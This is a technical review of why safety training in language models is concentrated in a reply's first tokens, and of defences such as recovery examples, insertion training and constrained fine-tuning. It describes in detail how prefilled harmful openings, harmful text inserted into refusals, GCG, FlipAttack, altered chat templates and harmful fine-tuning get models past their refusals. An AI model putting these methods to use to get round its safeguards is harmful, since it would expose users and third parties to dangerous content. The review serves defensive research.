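Qi and colleagues attribute this dependence to what the model sees in training. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, attribute it to language models' tendency to continue whatever they have begun. Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens over the course of the reply. These explanations could all be partly true, but some have much more evidence than others.

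### What the model never sees

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate replies that people have written, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then refuses to finish it. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own replies. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so the reward model has almost no harmful continuations to penalise. Qi and colleagues conclude that neither method specifies how far into a reply the safe behaviour should extend.

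A reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training can make a harmful reply unlikely by changing only the first token. Suppose training must make a particular 200-token harmful answer a million times less likely. It could cut the probability of the first token by a factor of a million and leave the other 199 alone. Or it could cut the probability of every token by about 7%, since 0.933^200 is also about one in a million. Both changes make the full answer equally unlikely. If a prefill supplies the start of the answer, the first model would continue just as the base model does. The second model, if it moved the lost probability to refusals, would have a 7% chance of refusing at each token and a 97% chance of doing so within 50 tokens. Nothing in the training objective favours the second solution over the first.

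The argument explains why learning stops in reinforcement learning, but it explains less well why learning starts at the opening of a response. A model that had not yet learned to refuse would write many harmful answers, and the penalties would apply to their later tokens too. However, supervised fine-tuning usually comes first, so the model may already open with refusals when reinforcement learning begins.

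DPO is a harder case because each rejected reply is a complete harmful answer, so the model does see late harmful tokens in training. For DPO, the factorisation matters more than the lack of exposure. DPO multiplies the gradient from each pair of replies by σ(−βk), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant and k measures how far training has shifted the model from the harmful answer towards the refusal. The factor starts at 0.5. With β = 0.1, making the harmful answer's first token a million times less likely adds 13.8 to k and lowers the factor to 0.20 for every token in the pair, so a change to one token removes much of the gradient from all the others.

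Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a formal version of the exposure argument. Let h_t be the expected harm of the finished reply once its first t tokens are fixed. Young proves that position t contributes

E[ Cov( h_t , ∇ log P(y_t | y_1 … y_(t−1)) ) ]

to the gradient of expected harm. The covariance is over the possible choices of token t, the outer average is over the replies the model itself writes, and ∇ gives the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make a token more likely. If every choice of token leads to the same expected harm, the covariance is zero and the position teaches the model nothing about harm. Young calls the point after which the outcome is settled the harm horizon, and concludes that shallow alignment is the optimum for this objective, so better optimisation or more data would not remove it.

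That conclusion depends on whether the opening determines the outcome. Young also shows that the share of the variance in harm that each token position accounts for limits the gradient there. Suppose a model opens half of its replies harmfully and 99% of those stay harmful to the end. The opening then accounts for 98% of the variance. If only half of them stayed harmful, the opening would account for a third, and most of the training signal could come from later tokens. So training should be shallow mainly when harmful openings almost always lead to harmful endings.

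### Autoregressive consistency

Lyu and colleagues study this tendency to continue. In their definition, a base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of requests x and replies y if, for every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that at all later positions

p_base(y_(t+1) | x, y_1 … y_t) > 1 − ε.

In other words, after enough of a reply the base model is almost certain of each next token. They assume that this holds for refusals and harmful answers alike, and their theorem then takes four steps:

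1. A model gives every token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. When one token already has a probability above 1 − ε, changing the scores barely moves the probabilities. If A_t is the matrix of their derivatives, then ‖A_t‖² < 2ε.
2. Assume that the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters are no larger than a constant C. The derivatives of the probabilities are then smaller than C√(2ε).
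3. Each late token therefore adds less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε) to the gradient of the supervised loss. The same bound works for DPO, whose gradient is a weighted difference of such terms for the refusal and the harmful answer.
4. A small training step hardly changes the late tokens, which stay almost certain with a slightly larger ε, so the argument applies again at the next step. After a fixed number of steps, the late predictions are still close to the base model's.

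The fourth step requires a learning rate small enough to limit how far the parameters can move in total. Lyu and colleagues assume that training within this limit still teaches the model to open with a refusal. The theorem therefore explains why late tokens change little, but does not prove that early tokens change a lot.

The assumption of near-certainty is a bigger problem. Lyu and colleagues measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, using 256 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average probability rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. They describe this as a soft version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many words could continue a sentence equally well.

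At 0.5, however, the theorem's bound is too loose to be useful, because √(2ε) equals 1. A direct calculation is more informative. The supervised loss pushes up the correct token's score with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability, so a token at 0.1 gets a push of 0.9 and one at 0.5 still gets 0.5. A long refusal has a few surprising tokens at the start and hundreds of moderately predictable ones afterwards, so the later tokens could easily contribute more in total.

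Because a refusal can be worded in many equivalent ways, the explanation may still hold in a different form. If most of the uncertainty late in a refusal is about phrasing, the later tokens would produce plenty of gradient, but it would mainly affect which phrasing the model uses and have little effect on safety.

In supervised fine-tuning, the late tokens are part of refusals, so even very large gradients there would teach the model to continue refusing, not to stop partway through a harmful answer. The lack of examples of stopping explains that failure more directly. Autoregressive consistency helps explain more in DPO, where the model also trains on harmful answers, and in reinforcement learning, where it would explain why harmful openings so rarely lead to harmless endings.

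### A harmful span inside a refusal

If models tend to continue the most recent text, a harmful passage should be dangerous wherever it appears. To test this, Lyu and colleagues cut a refusal at a random point, added the first tokens of a harmful answer and let the model continue. The attack succeeded more than 75% of the time on Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B, and ten tokens could be enough to redirect the reply.

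They then gave Llama 2 7B Chat further training, either on ordinary refusals or on safety recovery examples, and compared the two positions for the harmful span:

| Further training | Span at the start, 25 tokens | Span inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Span at the start, 100 tokens | Span inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 76.6% | 84.3% | 85.8% |
| Safety recovery examples | 3.8% | 18.4% | 20.9% | 34.3% |

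After training on ordinary refusals, the model had no measurable protection from having already begun to refuse. Training on safety recovery examples helped in both positions, but a 25-token span of harmful text still succeeded almost five times as often inside a refusal as at the start of the reply. The model had learned to recover best from harmful text in the position where it appeared during training. Depth, counted in tokens from the start of the reply, is therefore an incomplete measure of protection.

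The exact rates are doubtful because they come from phrase matching on the next 50 tokens. The comparison between positions is more reliable because both were scored by the same rule, but it may be biased too. A model that has just apologised might drop the subject without apologising again, and the test would count that as a successful attack. Having a judge read the continuations would settle this.

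The result also doesn't favour autoregressive consistency over the exposure argument. Ordinary training data contain no replies that refuse, turn harmful and refuse again, so Qi and colleagues would expect the same failure. The experiment is, however, evidence against the idea that a refusal at the start is enough to keep the rest of the reply safe.

### Signal decay

Bach and colleagues give two reasons to expect the training signal to weaken later in the reply. First, early tokens have shorter dependency chains, while the signal for later tokens is diluted as it passes through a longer context. Second, early tokens influence all later predictions, so the parameters that affect them receive gradients from many terms of the loss.

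They assert these claims without deriving them. They define a suitable measure, the size of the gradient of log P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) at each position, but rely on the KL curve and token counts as evidence. The point about dependency chains is also doubtful for a transformer, the architecture behind these models, because every token passes through the same number of layers and attention connects it directly to any earlier token. A long chain from the first token to the last is a feature of older recurrent networks, which process text one step at a time.

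Another problem is that the paper's formula for accumulated error counts a high KL divergence between the aligned and base models at the start as error, while elsewhere the paper treats it as a sign that safety training worked there. The formula adds up this divergence at each earlier position, multiplied by that position's influence on the current one.

Qi and colleagues measured gradients by position while fine-tuning Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, which is the opposite of safety training. Both the gradients and the loss were much larger for the first few tokens. The aligned model assigned very low probability to a harmful opening, but much higher probability to the rest of the answer once it had begun. This difference in probability could alone explain the larger early gradients, without any separate tendency for gradients to shrink along the reply.

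Bach and colleagues treat base-favored tokens, which are more likely under the base model than under the aligned model, as a marker of incomplete learning. But because probabilities add up to 1, some tokens must be base-favored whenever the two models differ. Even a perfectly safe model would have plenty of them, including every token it had learned to avoid. The counts also don't fit the explanation well, since they were higher at the start of the reply, where learning should be most complete. Bach and colleagues attribute the high early counts to competition between the two models' preferences and the later ones to weak gradients, but using a separate explanation for each end of the reply would let them account for almost any pattern.

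The mismatch between Llama versions also affects these counts. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, lists matching base models for its training experiments, so those experiments should not have this problem.

Their best evidence is that lowering the scores of tokens favored by the base model while Llama 3.1 8B was writing cut the success rate of a four-token prefill from 47.5% to 0.2%. The difference between the two models evidently contains something useful for safety. But this result doesn't fit the theory well, because exaggerating the difference can only help if safety training had already left a useful one at those positions. The signal may be weak there rather than absent, or the fifth token may be too early for much decay.

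### Telling the explanations apart

The success of safety recovery examples doesn't show which of these explanations is right, because all three are consistent with it. The examples supply what Qi and colleagues say is missing. Lyu and colleagues would expect them to produce a large gradient, because a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer is very surprising to a base model. Young derives a similar remedy from the harm horizon.

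Models that don't write from left to right offer a better test. *Beyond Token Positions* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which start with a fully masked reply and can fill in its positions in any order. Refusal words still appeared mostly in the first 8% of steps and near the beginning of the text. Placing a short compliant phrase at the start of a 128-token reply raised LLaDA's attack success rate from 1.3% to 93.9%, while placing it three quarters of the way through raised the rate to only 29.7%.

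So the opening can matter most even when the model doesn't have to generate it first. This is hard to explain by dependency chains. It fits the data explanation better, because 97% of LLaDA's safe replies on one benchmark followed the same stock pattern, usually beginning with an apology. But some of the difference is mechanical, since a phrase three quarters of the way through a reply leaves little room for harmful instructions after it.

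Other studies changed the training text and kept ordinary left-to-right models. *FalseReject* (2025) fine-tuned models on structured reasoning about requests that sound harmful but aren't. Their divergence from the base model stayed high after the first five tokens, well above that of the official chat versions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess a conversation before committing to a decision, and reports that the effect of safety training moved from the opening words to the assessment and decision. Both results suggest that safety training can affect more than the start of a reply even when a model predicts one token at a time. Neither result is conclusive, because a distinctive reasoning style would also keep a model far from its base version throughout a reply.

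The training objective may matter as well. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained three base models with supervised fine-tuning, with supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, and with ORPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. For Llama 3.1 8B, attack success on one set of jailbreaks was 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning on reasoning, and 1.2% after ORPO. In Llama and Qwen, the internal signal for refusal peaked in the middle layers after ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO, but rose gradually through the network after fine-tuning on reasoning.

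Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the training method, not just the data, shapes refusal. This is a bit too strong, because adding written reasoning changes the text that the model learns from, and ORPO used 11,179 prompts while the other methods used 20,000. They measured which internal components produce a refusal, but not how far into a reply the protection reaches. Prefill tests on their models would be an easy way to study how the two are related.

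Two further experiments would better distinguish the explanations. Researchers could train a model on refusals that open normally but continue in ways the base model can't predict. If Lyu and colleagues are right, this training should change the model's predictions late in a refusal. If the missing examples are the main problem, the model should still continue a harmful answer after a prefill. To test signal decay, researchers could compare the gradients from equally surprising tokens at positions 1 and 100, since any consistent difference would have to come from something other than surprise.

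Because all positions share the same parameters, training on the opening can also change late predictions by accident. Young therefore expects the trained model to diverge somewhat from the base model at late positions, but not to become more likely to turn to a refusal after a harmful opening. Measuring that likelihood in both models would show whether the late divergence is related to safety.

### Reliance on the template region

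These explanations all concern positions in the reply, but the template region comes before the reply and is the same in every training example.

Because of this, a model could learn either to refuse all harmful requests or to refuse only those followed by a particular header, and both rules would give the same loss on every training example. The argument from missing data extends to this case, because ordinary training contains no harmful requests without the header. But that explains only why training would allow a model to depend on the template, not why a model would end up with the narrower rule.

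This dependence may arise partly because the model predicts the first token of its reply at the last token of the template. If safety training mostly changes that prediction, it mostly changes what the model computes at the end of the template. The second argument from Bach and colleagues may also apply better to the template than to the reply. Every reply token can attend to the template, so the loss on every reply token can adjust what the model stores there. However, neither point is specific to safety.

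A fixed template also can't be the whole cause, because models trained with fixed templates differ widely in how they respond when the template changes, even when they share a base model, as Llama 2 and Vicuna do. The amount of safety data might explain these differences, or the variety of formats it appeared in.

Researchers could test this by training four copies of one base model, with a single template or many and with or without safety recovery examples, and then trying each copy with prefills and with missing markers. If each weakness comes from its own gap in the data, varied templates should mainly help with missing markers, and recovery examples should mainly help with prefills. If both weaknesses come from relying on the first token of the reply, recovery examples should also help when the markers are missing, because a model that failed to refuse at the start could still stop a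 few words later.

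## Training a model to refuse beyond the opening words

If models fail to stop partway through a harmful reply because their training data contain no examples of doing so, a developer can write such examples and add them. Qi and colleagues did this in 2024 with only 256 harmful requests. Later researchers have mostly built on their method or used it as a baseline.

### The basic recipe

A safety recovery example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Qi and colleagues took most of the requests from a public collection of red-teaming prompts and made sure none appeared in their tests. Llama 2 7B Chat, the model they were about to train, wrote the refusals. The harmful answers came from a copy of that model whose safety training they had removed.

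During training, the model receives the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. Half the time k is 0, which makes an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise k is a random whole number from 1 to 100. The harmful answer often stops mid-sentence, so the full reply starts to give instructions, breaks off and refuses.

The training also needs ordinary conversations, or the model may become less useful. Qi and colleagues took harmless instructions x′ from a public dataset called Alpaca and had the original model write the replies y′. The model then learns to minimise

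0.2 × E[−ln P(r | x, h_1 … h_k)] + 0.8 × E[−ln P(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over the examples and the random values of k. The loss counts the refusal but not the harmful opening, so the model gets no practice at writing harmful text. Each batch had 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones, which produces the weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

This is very little training. Ten passes through 256 examples take 160 steps and include about 1,280 harmful openings, or roughly 13 of each length.

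The effect on attack success was large:

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5-token prefill | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10-token prefill | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20-token prefill | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40-token prefill | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

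The last four rows are the most interesting because the training data contained nothing like these attacks. GCG searches for a string of characters to add to a request so that the model is likely to begin its reply with an affirmative phrase. The sampling attack generates replies under dozens of settings and keeps the most harmful one. Both work by getting the model past its usual refusal opening, so a model that can still refuse later in its reply should resist them better. GCG still succeeded on HEx-PHI about half as often as before, but these figures average the three most successful of ten runs, so they are close to a worst case.

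When Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on ordinary refusals alone, 25-token prefills still succeeded about three quarters of the time, so the harmful openings in the training data made the difference.

### Past the trained depth

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with recovery training. At 500 tokens, it refused only 47% to 61% of requests, while the original model almost never refused. The protection extends well past the trained depth, but it is much weaker there.

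Lyu and colleagues found that the weakening can begin soon after the trained length. Their recovery training used harmful openings of exactly 50 tokens. Prefills then succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B 1.3% of the time at 25 tokens and 4.2% at 50, but 20.6% at 75 and 29.0% at 100. Llama 2's rate rose more gradually, from 9.0% at 50 tokens to 20.9% at 100. Training on a single length probably made the problem worse, but Llama 3.1 still seems to have learned to recover based partly on the position in the reply, and not only on the harmful content.

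A developer could train on longer openings, which Zhang and colleagues regard as an arms race between the depth of the attack and the depth of the training. This would require long harmful answers and much longer training sequences. But training at a few widely spaced depths, up to several thousand tokens, might be enough to teach a model that depth is irrelevant. None of the studies discussed here tried this.

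### The cost in usefulness

Qi and colleagues measured usefulness with AlpacaEval, in which a judge compares the model's replies with those of an older OpenAI model. The win rate fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. But AlpacaEval consists of single instructions, much like the Alpaca data they used to preserve usefulness. The benchmark would probably miss problems in longer conversations, and it isn't designed to detect over-refusal.

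*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* tested for both on five models, with recovery training as a baseline. In this table, the jailbreak column averages six prompt-based attacks, the XSTest column gives the share of harmless but alarming-sounding questions that the model answered, and MT-Bench scores multi-turn conversations out of 10. Each cell shows the figures before and after recovery training.

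| Model | Jailbreak success | XSTest questions answered | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

These side effects are much larger than they appeared on AlpacaEval. After the training, Llama 3 refused about three quarters of the harmless questions. The test had only 50 questions, so each one is worth two points, but a drop of 72 points is too large to be noise.

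Gemma 2 9B did no worse on either measure, but it also gained little protection from the jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues also found no increase in over-refusal when they gave Gemma 2 9B this training. It refused 12.8% of XSTest prompts, compared with 14.0% for the original. A developer who tested only this model would think recovery training had no effect on over-refusal.

The over-refusal may come from the recipe's ordinary examples. These come from a general instruction set, which probably contains few requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, so the model gets little practice at telling such requests from harmful ones. Adding some would be easy, although it might not repair the damage to longer conversations.

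### Harmful text later in the reply

Recovery training puts the harmful text at the start of the reply, and the model remains weaker when harmful text appears after a refusal has begun. Lyu and colleagues tried to fix this by training on harmful text at many positions. For each request, they start with a complete refusal and the first 50 tokens of a harmful answer, and then:

1. Cut the refusal at 32 random points and add the harmful text after each cut, which gives 32 partial replies.
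2. Give each partial reply the score H − R. H is the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the next part of the harmful answer. R is the highest such average for any of four stock refusal openings.
3. Pick the partial reply with the highest score, which is the one where the model most strongly favours continuing over refusing.
4. Train the model to write the refusal from that point.

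The model changes as it trains, so the search has to be repeated at every step. Lyu and colleagues compared this insertion training with 50-token recovery training. The figures show how often the next 50 tokens contained no refusal phrase:

| Model and length of harmful text | At the start, recovery training | At the start, insertion training | Inside a refusal, recovery training | Inside a refusal, insertion training |
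|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 25 tokens | 3.8% | 6.5% | 18.4% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 7B, 100 tokens | 20.9% | 21.2% | 34.3% | 5.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 25 tokens | 1.3% | 1.6% | 18.3% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 100 tokens | 29.0% | 23.1% | 35.3% | 10.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 25 tokens | 7.1% | 13.8% | 13.2% | 0.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 100 tokens | 22.6% | 29.2% | 24.8% | 6.6% |

Insertion training worked much better against harmful text inside a refusal. Against a plain prefill, it worked about as well for Llama 2, better for Llama 3.1 at 100 tokens, and worse for Gemma.

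The model given insertion training resisted most plain prefills, which are harmful from the first token, even though its training examples always had at least one token of the refusal before the harmful text. Recovery training, which puts the harmful text at the start of the reply, transferred less well to harmful text in the middle. Varying the position of the harmful text apparently teaches a model something more general than always putting it first.

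It isn't clear how much the search for the worst position contributes. Lyu and colleagues didn't test a version that picks one random position, which would take far less compute than scoring 32 partial replies for every harmful example. They also ran four automated jailbreaks, and GCG's success rate fell from 34.5% to 2.5%, but they compared the trained model only with the original Llama 2. They report no scores for usefulness or over-refusal, which is the most serious gap. Recovery training made some models refuse most harmless XSTest questions, and insertion training could easily do the same.

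### Penalising the base model's preferences

Bach and colleagues call their method targeted completion because it is meant to complete what safety training started. It lowers the influence of tokens that the base model favours more than the aligned model does, without giving the model refusals to copy.

At each position in a harmful answer, they subtract the aligned model's logits from the base model's. They then select the 100 tokens with the largest differences. The penalty is

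λ × Σ (logit of v)²,

summed over those 100 tokens, where λ sets its strength. It grows slightly when the base model favours a larger share of the vocabulary. To keep the model useful, they also train it to imitate a teacher with the logits

1.2 × aligned − 0.2 × base,

which exaggerates whatever the original alignment training changed. The penalty used 330 harmful requests with answers, and the imitation used school maths problems.

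The penalty is a bit odd because squaring a logit pulls it towards zero from either side, so a token with a strongly negative logit would become more likely, not less. Perhaps few of the selected tokens have negative logits, but penalising only positive logits would be closer to the stated aim.

The success rate of prefill attacks fell from 23.0% to 0.5% on Llama 2 7B, from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen3 8B. It fell proportionally less on Qwen 2.5 7B, from 85.9% to 44.3%. Scores on five multiple-choice benchmarks changed by at most about a point, but these benchmarks don't measure over-refusal or conversation quality.

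It is unclear whether targeted completion works better than recovery examples. Bach and colleagues compared them only on Llama 2, where prefill attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time with targeted completion and 0.8% with recovery examples. If they used 384 prompts, as they did for Qwen3, the difference is a single reply. It would have been more useful to compare the methods on models where many attacks still succeeded with targeted completion.

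They also report that Qwen3 reasoned explicitly about safety more often after the training, in 60.2% of replies to prefilled requests compared with 37.8% before. They see this as a move towards preventing harm through deliberation, but their counts only weakly support that view. After the training, 85% of the replies with such reasoning were safe, compared with 82% of the replies without it. Replies became safer both with and without the reasoning, so it may have contributed little to the improvement.

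### Several independent ways to refuse

A model can learn to refuse at more positions while still depending on a single internal signal. *Fail-Closed Alignment* gives an example in Gemma 2 9B. FlipAttack, a jailbreak that disguises a request by reversing its word order, succeeded 82.0% of the time both before and after recovery training. In the trained model, the attack reduced activity along the refusal direction by 96.4%. Restoring that activity cut the success rate to zero, while adding a random vector of the same size left it at 80.0%.

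The paper proposes a method that builds several refusal mechanisms over ten rounds of training. Each round begins by finding a direction in the activations whose removal stops the model from refusing. The method then removes this direction, along with all those found earlier, from every layer while the model learns to refuse harmful requests without them. On harmless requests, the method removes nothing and uses a KL penalty to keep the replies close to the original model's.

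The method seems to create backups. Removing all ten directions from the trained Llama 3 8B raised attack success from 0% to 1%. In a variant that removed only the newest direction during each round, removing all ten afterwards raised attack success to 97%.

The six prompt-based jailbreaks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time across the five models, compared with 11.1% for recovery training. Over-refusal was also much lower, and Llama 3 still answered 92% of the XSTest questions. Some of the reduction in over-refusal probably comes from the training data, which included 200 other XSTest prompts. Recovery training uses no such examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having several mechanisms. Each training step takes about twice as much compute as in recovery training.

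The training worked much less consistently against prefills, which afterward succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, but 83.5% to 87.5% of the time on Llama 3. Yet Llama 3 best resisted the prompt-based jailbreaks, which succeeded only 0.5% of the time on average. A model can therefore start refusals in several ways and still be unable to reliably stop a harmful reply. This fits the training data, in which every refusal begins at the first token. The paper acknowledges that some models may still need training on prefills.

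*INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a comparison of seven defences on Qwen 2.5 7B. Two of them, ReFAT and ART, train a model to keep refusing after a refusal direction is removed. Both made this model more vulnerable to a prefilled opening. Its average harm score under prefill, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.101 with no defence to 0.302 with ART and 0.528 with ReFAT.

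### Varied openings and explicit assessment

Brugere and colleagues' method mainly defends against people who edit a model's weights to remove refusals, but one part is a form of recovery training, in which the model learns to refuse after a compliant opening. The software draws a new opening for every prompt at every step, which should make it harder for the model to memorise particular phrases. They train on the model's own refusals and leave out any harmful request that it originally answered, so this part reinforces existing refusals without adding new ones.

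The harm score under prefill fell from 0.101 to 0.022. Over-refusal rose only from 5.1% to 6.4%, and general knowledge scores didn't change. The low starting score shows that the test was mild. Bach and colleagues reported that prefill attacks succeeded 85.9% of the time on the same model, using longer prefills and a different measure. The result is useful because most casual attackers would try friendly openings, but it provides little evidence about whether the model would stop once a reply already contains harmful instructions.

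*ShallowDefend* trains a model to assess the conversation before deciding whether to refuse, and keeps that decision early in the reply. The early tokens then contain a written judgement that the decision can depend on, instead of a stock apology. But the assessment is part of the reply, so someone who controls the opening could supply a false assessment or skip it. A model trained to assess only at the start might then fail to refuse later. This matters less on a hosted service that doesn't accept prefills, where an early assessment could lead the model to refuse a disguised request before it writes any harmful text.

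### Training against changed templates

All the methods so far keep the template fixed. In *ChatBug*, Jiang and colleagues used adversarial training to repair failures caused by missing or altered markers, training the model to refuse under these attacks. After 20 epochs (passes through the training data), the attacks almost never succeeded, but the MT-Bench score had fallen from 6.28 to 6.02. After only 5 epochs, the protection did not fully transfer.

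The loss of 0.26 points is smaller than the losses from recovery training on four of the five models above, but the two studies used different training data, so this doesn't show that template problems are easier to fix. The number of epochs needed is more worrying, because a model trained 20 times on the same few altered templates may memorise them. Llama 3 already refused under an unfamiliar template without special training, so broader transfer is possible. Drawing a random template for each safety example might achieve it with less training, much as Brugere and colleagues drew new openings at every step.

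### How to judge a repaired model

Test prefills should come from a different source than the training examples, as they did in Qi and colleagues' tests. When the prefills are short openings, developers can leave some phrasings out of training and use them only for testing.

Because every recovery example pairs harmful text with a plainly harmful request, the model could also learn to judge only the request and not what it has written. It would then pass all the prefill tests above but fail when a disguised request leads to a harmful reply, which is when recovery matters most. Testers could check for this by prefilling a harmful answer after an innocent-sounding request and seeing whether the model still stops.

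Tests should go past the trained depth. In Lyu and colleagues' results for Llama 3.1, attack success rose fivefold by 75 tokens, which a test ending at 50 tokens would have missed.

Tests that place harmful text later in the reply should also vary the text before it. Lyu and colleagues always placed the harmful text after part of a refusal, but real replies are more likely to begin as a legitimate answer and gradually become harmful, such as when a general explanation turns into a set of instructions. A model that has learned to return to an interrupted refusal might not stop in that case, because there is no refusal to return to.

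None of the studies of recovery training, insertion training, targeted completion, multiple refusal mechanisms or varied openings reports results without the usual template markers. They therefore don't show whether a model that recovers well from a harmful opening also refuses better when its template is missing. Developers can test this without new data by running the existing requests in a few formats that the model never saw in training.

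Over-refusal tests need to cover the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals. Brugere and colleagues found that some defences had low harm scores because the models wrote gibberish or avoided the question. They therefore combined their measures into one score:

(1 − harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, K / K₀).

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and K₀ and K are general knowledge scores before and after the repair. Taking the minimum stops a good result on one measure from hiding a bad result on another.

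In their results for Qwen 2.5 7B, the model trained with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while it learns, had the lowest harm score under prefill of any defence, at 0.002. But only 83% of its replies addressed the question. Using the harm score for prefill alone, the formula therefore gives it about 0.82, which is lower than the 0.85 for the undefended model and the 0.92 for Brugere and colleagues' method.

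## Fine-tuning a safe model for a new task without losing its refusals

Companies often take a chat model that already refuses harmful requests and train it further for a task of their own, such as summarising conversations or solving maths problems. This can weaken the model's refusals even when nothing in the new data is harmful. If much of a model's safety depends on the opening words of its responses, a likely cause is that the training changes those words.

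When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples, the large gradients at the start of the reply changed the model's predictions most at the first few tokens. They also quickly raised the share of test requests that got a harmful answer, from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

Harmless data did less damage, but just as early. Fine-tuning on SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, raised the rate to 23.4%. In a separate analysis of the same task, the rate reached 22.1% after ten steps and rose only to 25.5% over the remaining 600 or so. Qi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the original model gives a very high probability to starting a helpful reply with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the summaries start straight away. Training therefore makes large changes to the first few predictions,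 which may also disrupt the openings of refusals.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on two general question sets, using either the human-written answers or answers the model had generated itself (*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*). Training on the model's own answers reduced its safety far less. A model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so this suggests that low-probability text causes the harm, but it doesn't show that this text has to come in the opening. A cleaner test would add the model's usual opening to each human-written answer and leave the rest unchanged.

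### Limiting how far the opening can move

Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that makes large changes to the first few tokens difficult. For a reply y to an input x, the loss is

L = −Σ (2/β_t) × ln σ(β_t × ln(P(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)) / P_aligned(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1)))).

P is the model in training and P_aligned is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The logarithm of P/P_aligned measures how much training has raised the token's log-probability. Because of the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), each further increase reduces the loss by less than the last, and β_t controls how soon this happens at position t. The factor 2/β_t keeps the first gradients the same size as in ordinary fine-tuning.

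The effect is easier to see in the gradient, which is the ordinary gradient for each token multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2σ(β_t × Δ_t), where Δ_t = ln P_aligned − ln P.

At the start the two models are identical, so Δ is 0 and w is 1. Suppose training then raises a token's log-probability by 1, which makes the token about 2.7 times as likely. Δ is now −1, so w is 2/(1 + e^2) ≈ 0.24 with β = 2 and 2/(1 + e^0.1) ≈ 0.95 with β = 0.1.

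| Rise in log-probability | Token is now more likely by a factor of | w, β = 0.1 | w, β = 0.5 | w, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 20 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.005 |

Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so training slows down quickly on the first five tokens and continues almost normally after them.

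The formula obstructs harmful training more than most ordinary training, even though no part of it measures harm. If a compliant opening to a dangerous request starts with a probability of one in a million, its log-probability has to rise by about 13 for the probability to reach 50%, and the weight is close to zero long before that. An opening for an ordinary task that starts at 20% needs a rise of only 0.9.

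The table gives the share of harmful answers after ordinary and constrained fine-tuning:

| Training data | Llama 2 7B, ordinary | Llama 2 7B, constrained | Gemma 1.1 7B, ordinary | Gemma 1.1 7B, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Examples of total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger phrase (tested with the phrase) | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
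| SAMSum summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| GSM8K maths problems | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Constrained fine-tuning usually lowered task performance only slightly compared with ordinary fine-tuning. Llama's summary score fell from 51.7 to 50.1, and its score on database queries from 99.1 to 98.5. The loss was larger on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, but constrained fine-tuning raised it to only 37.4%. The constraint removed about a quarter of the improvement to prevent a rise in harmful answers of under two points. It did not lower Gemma's accuracy on the same task.

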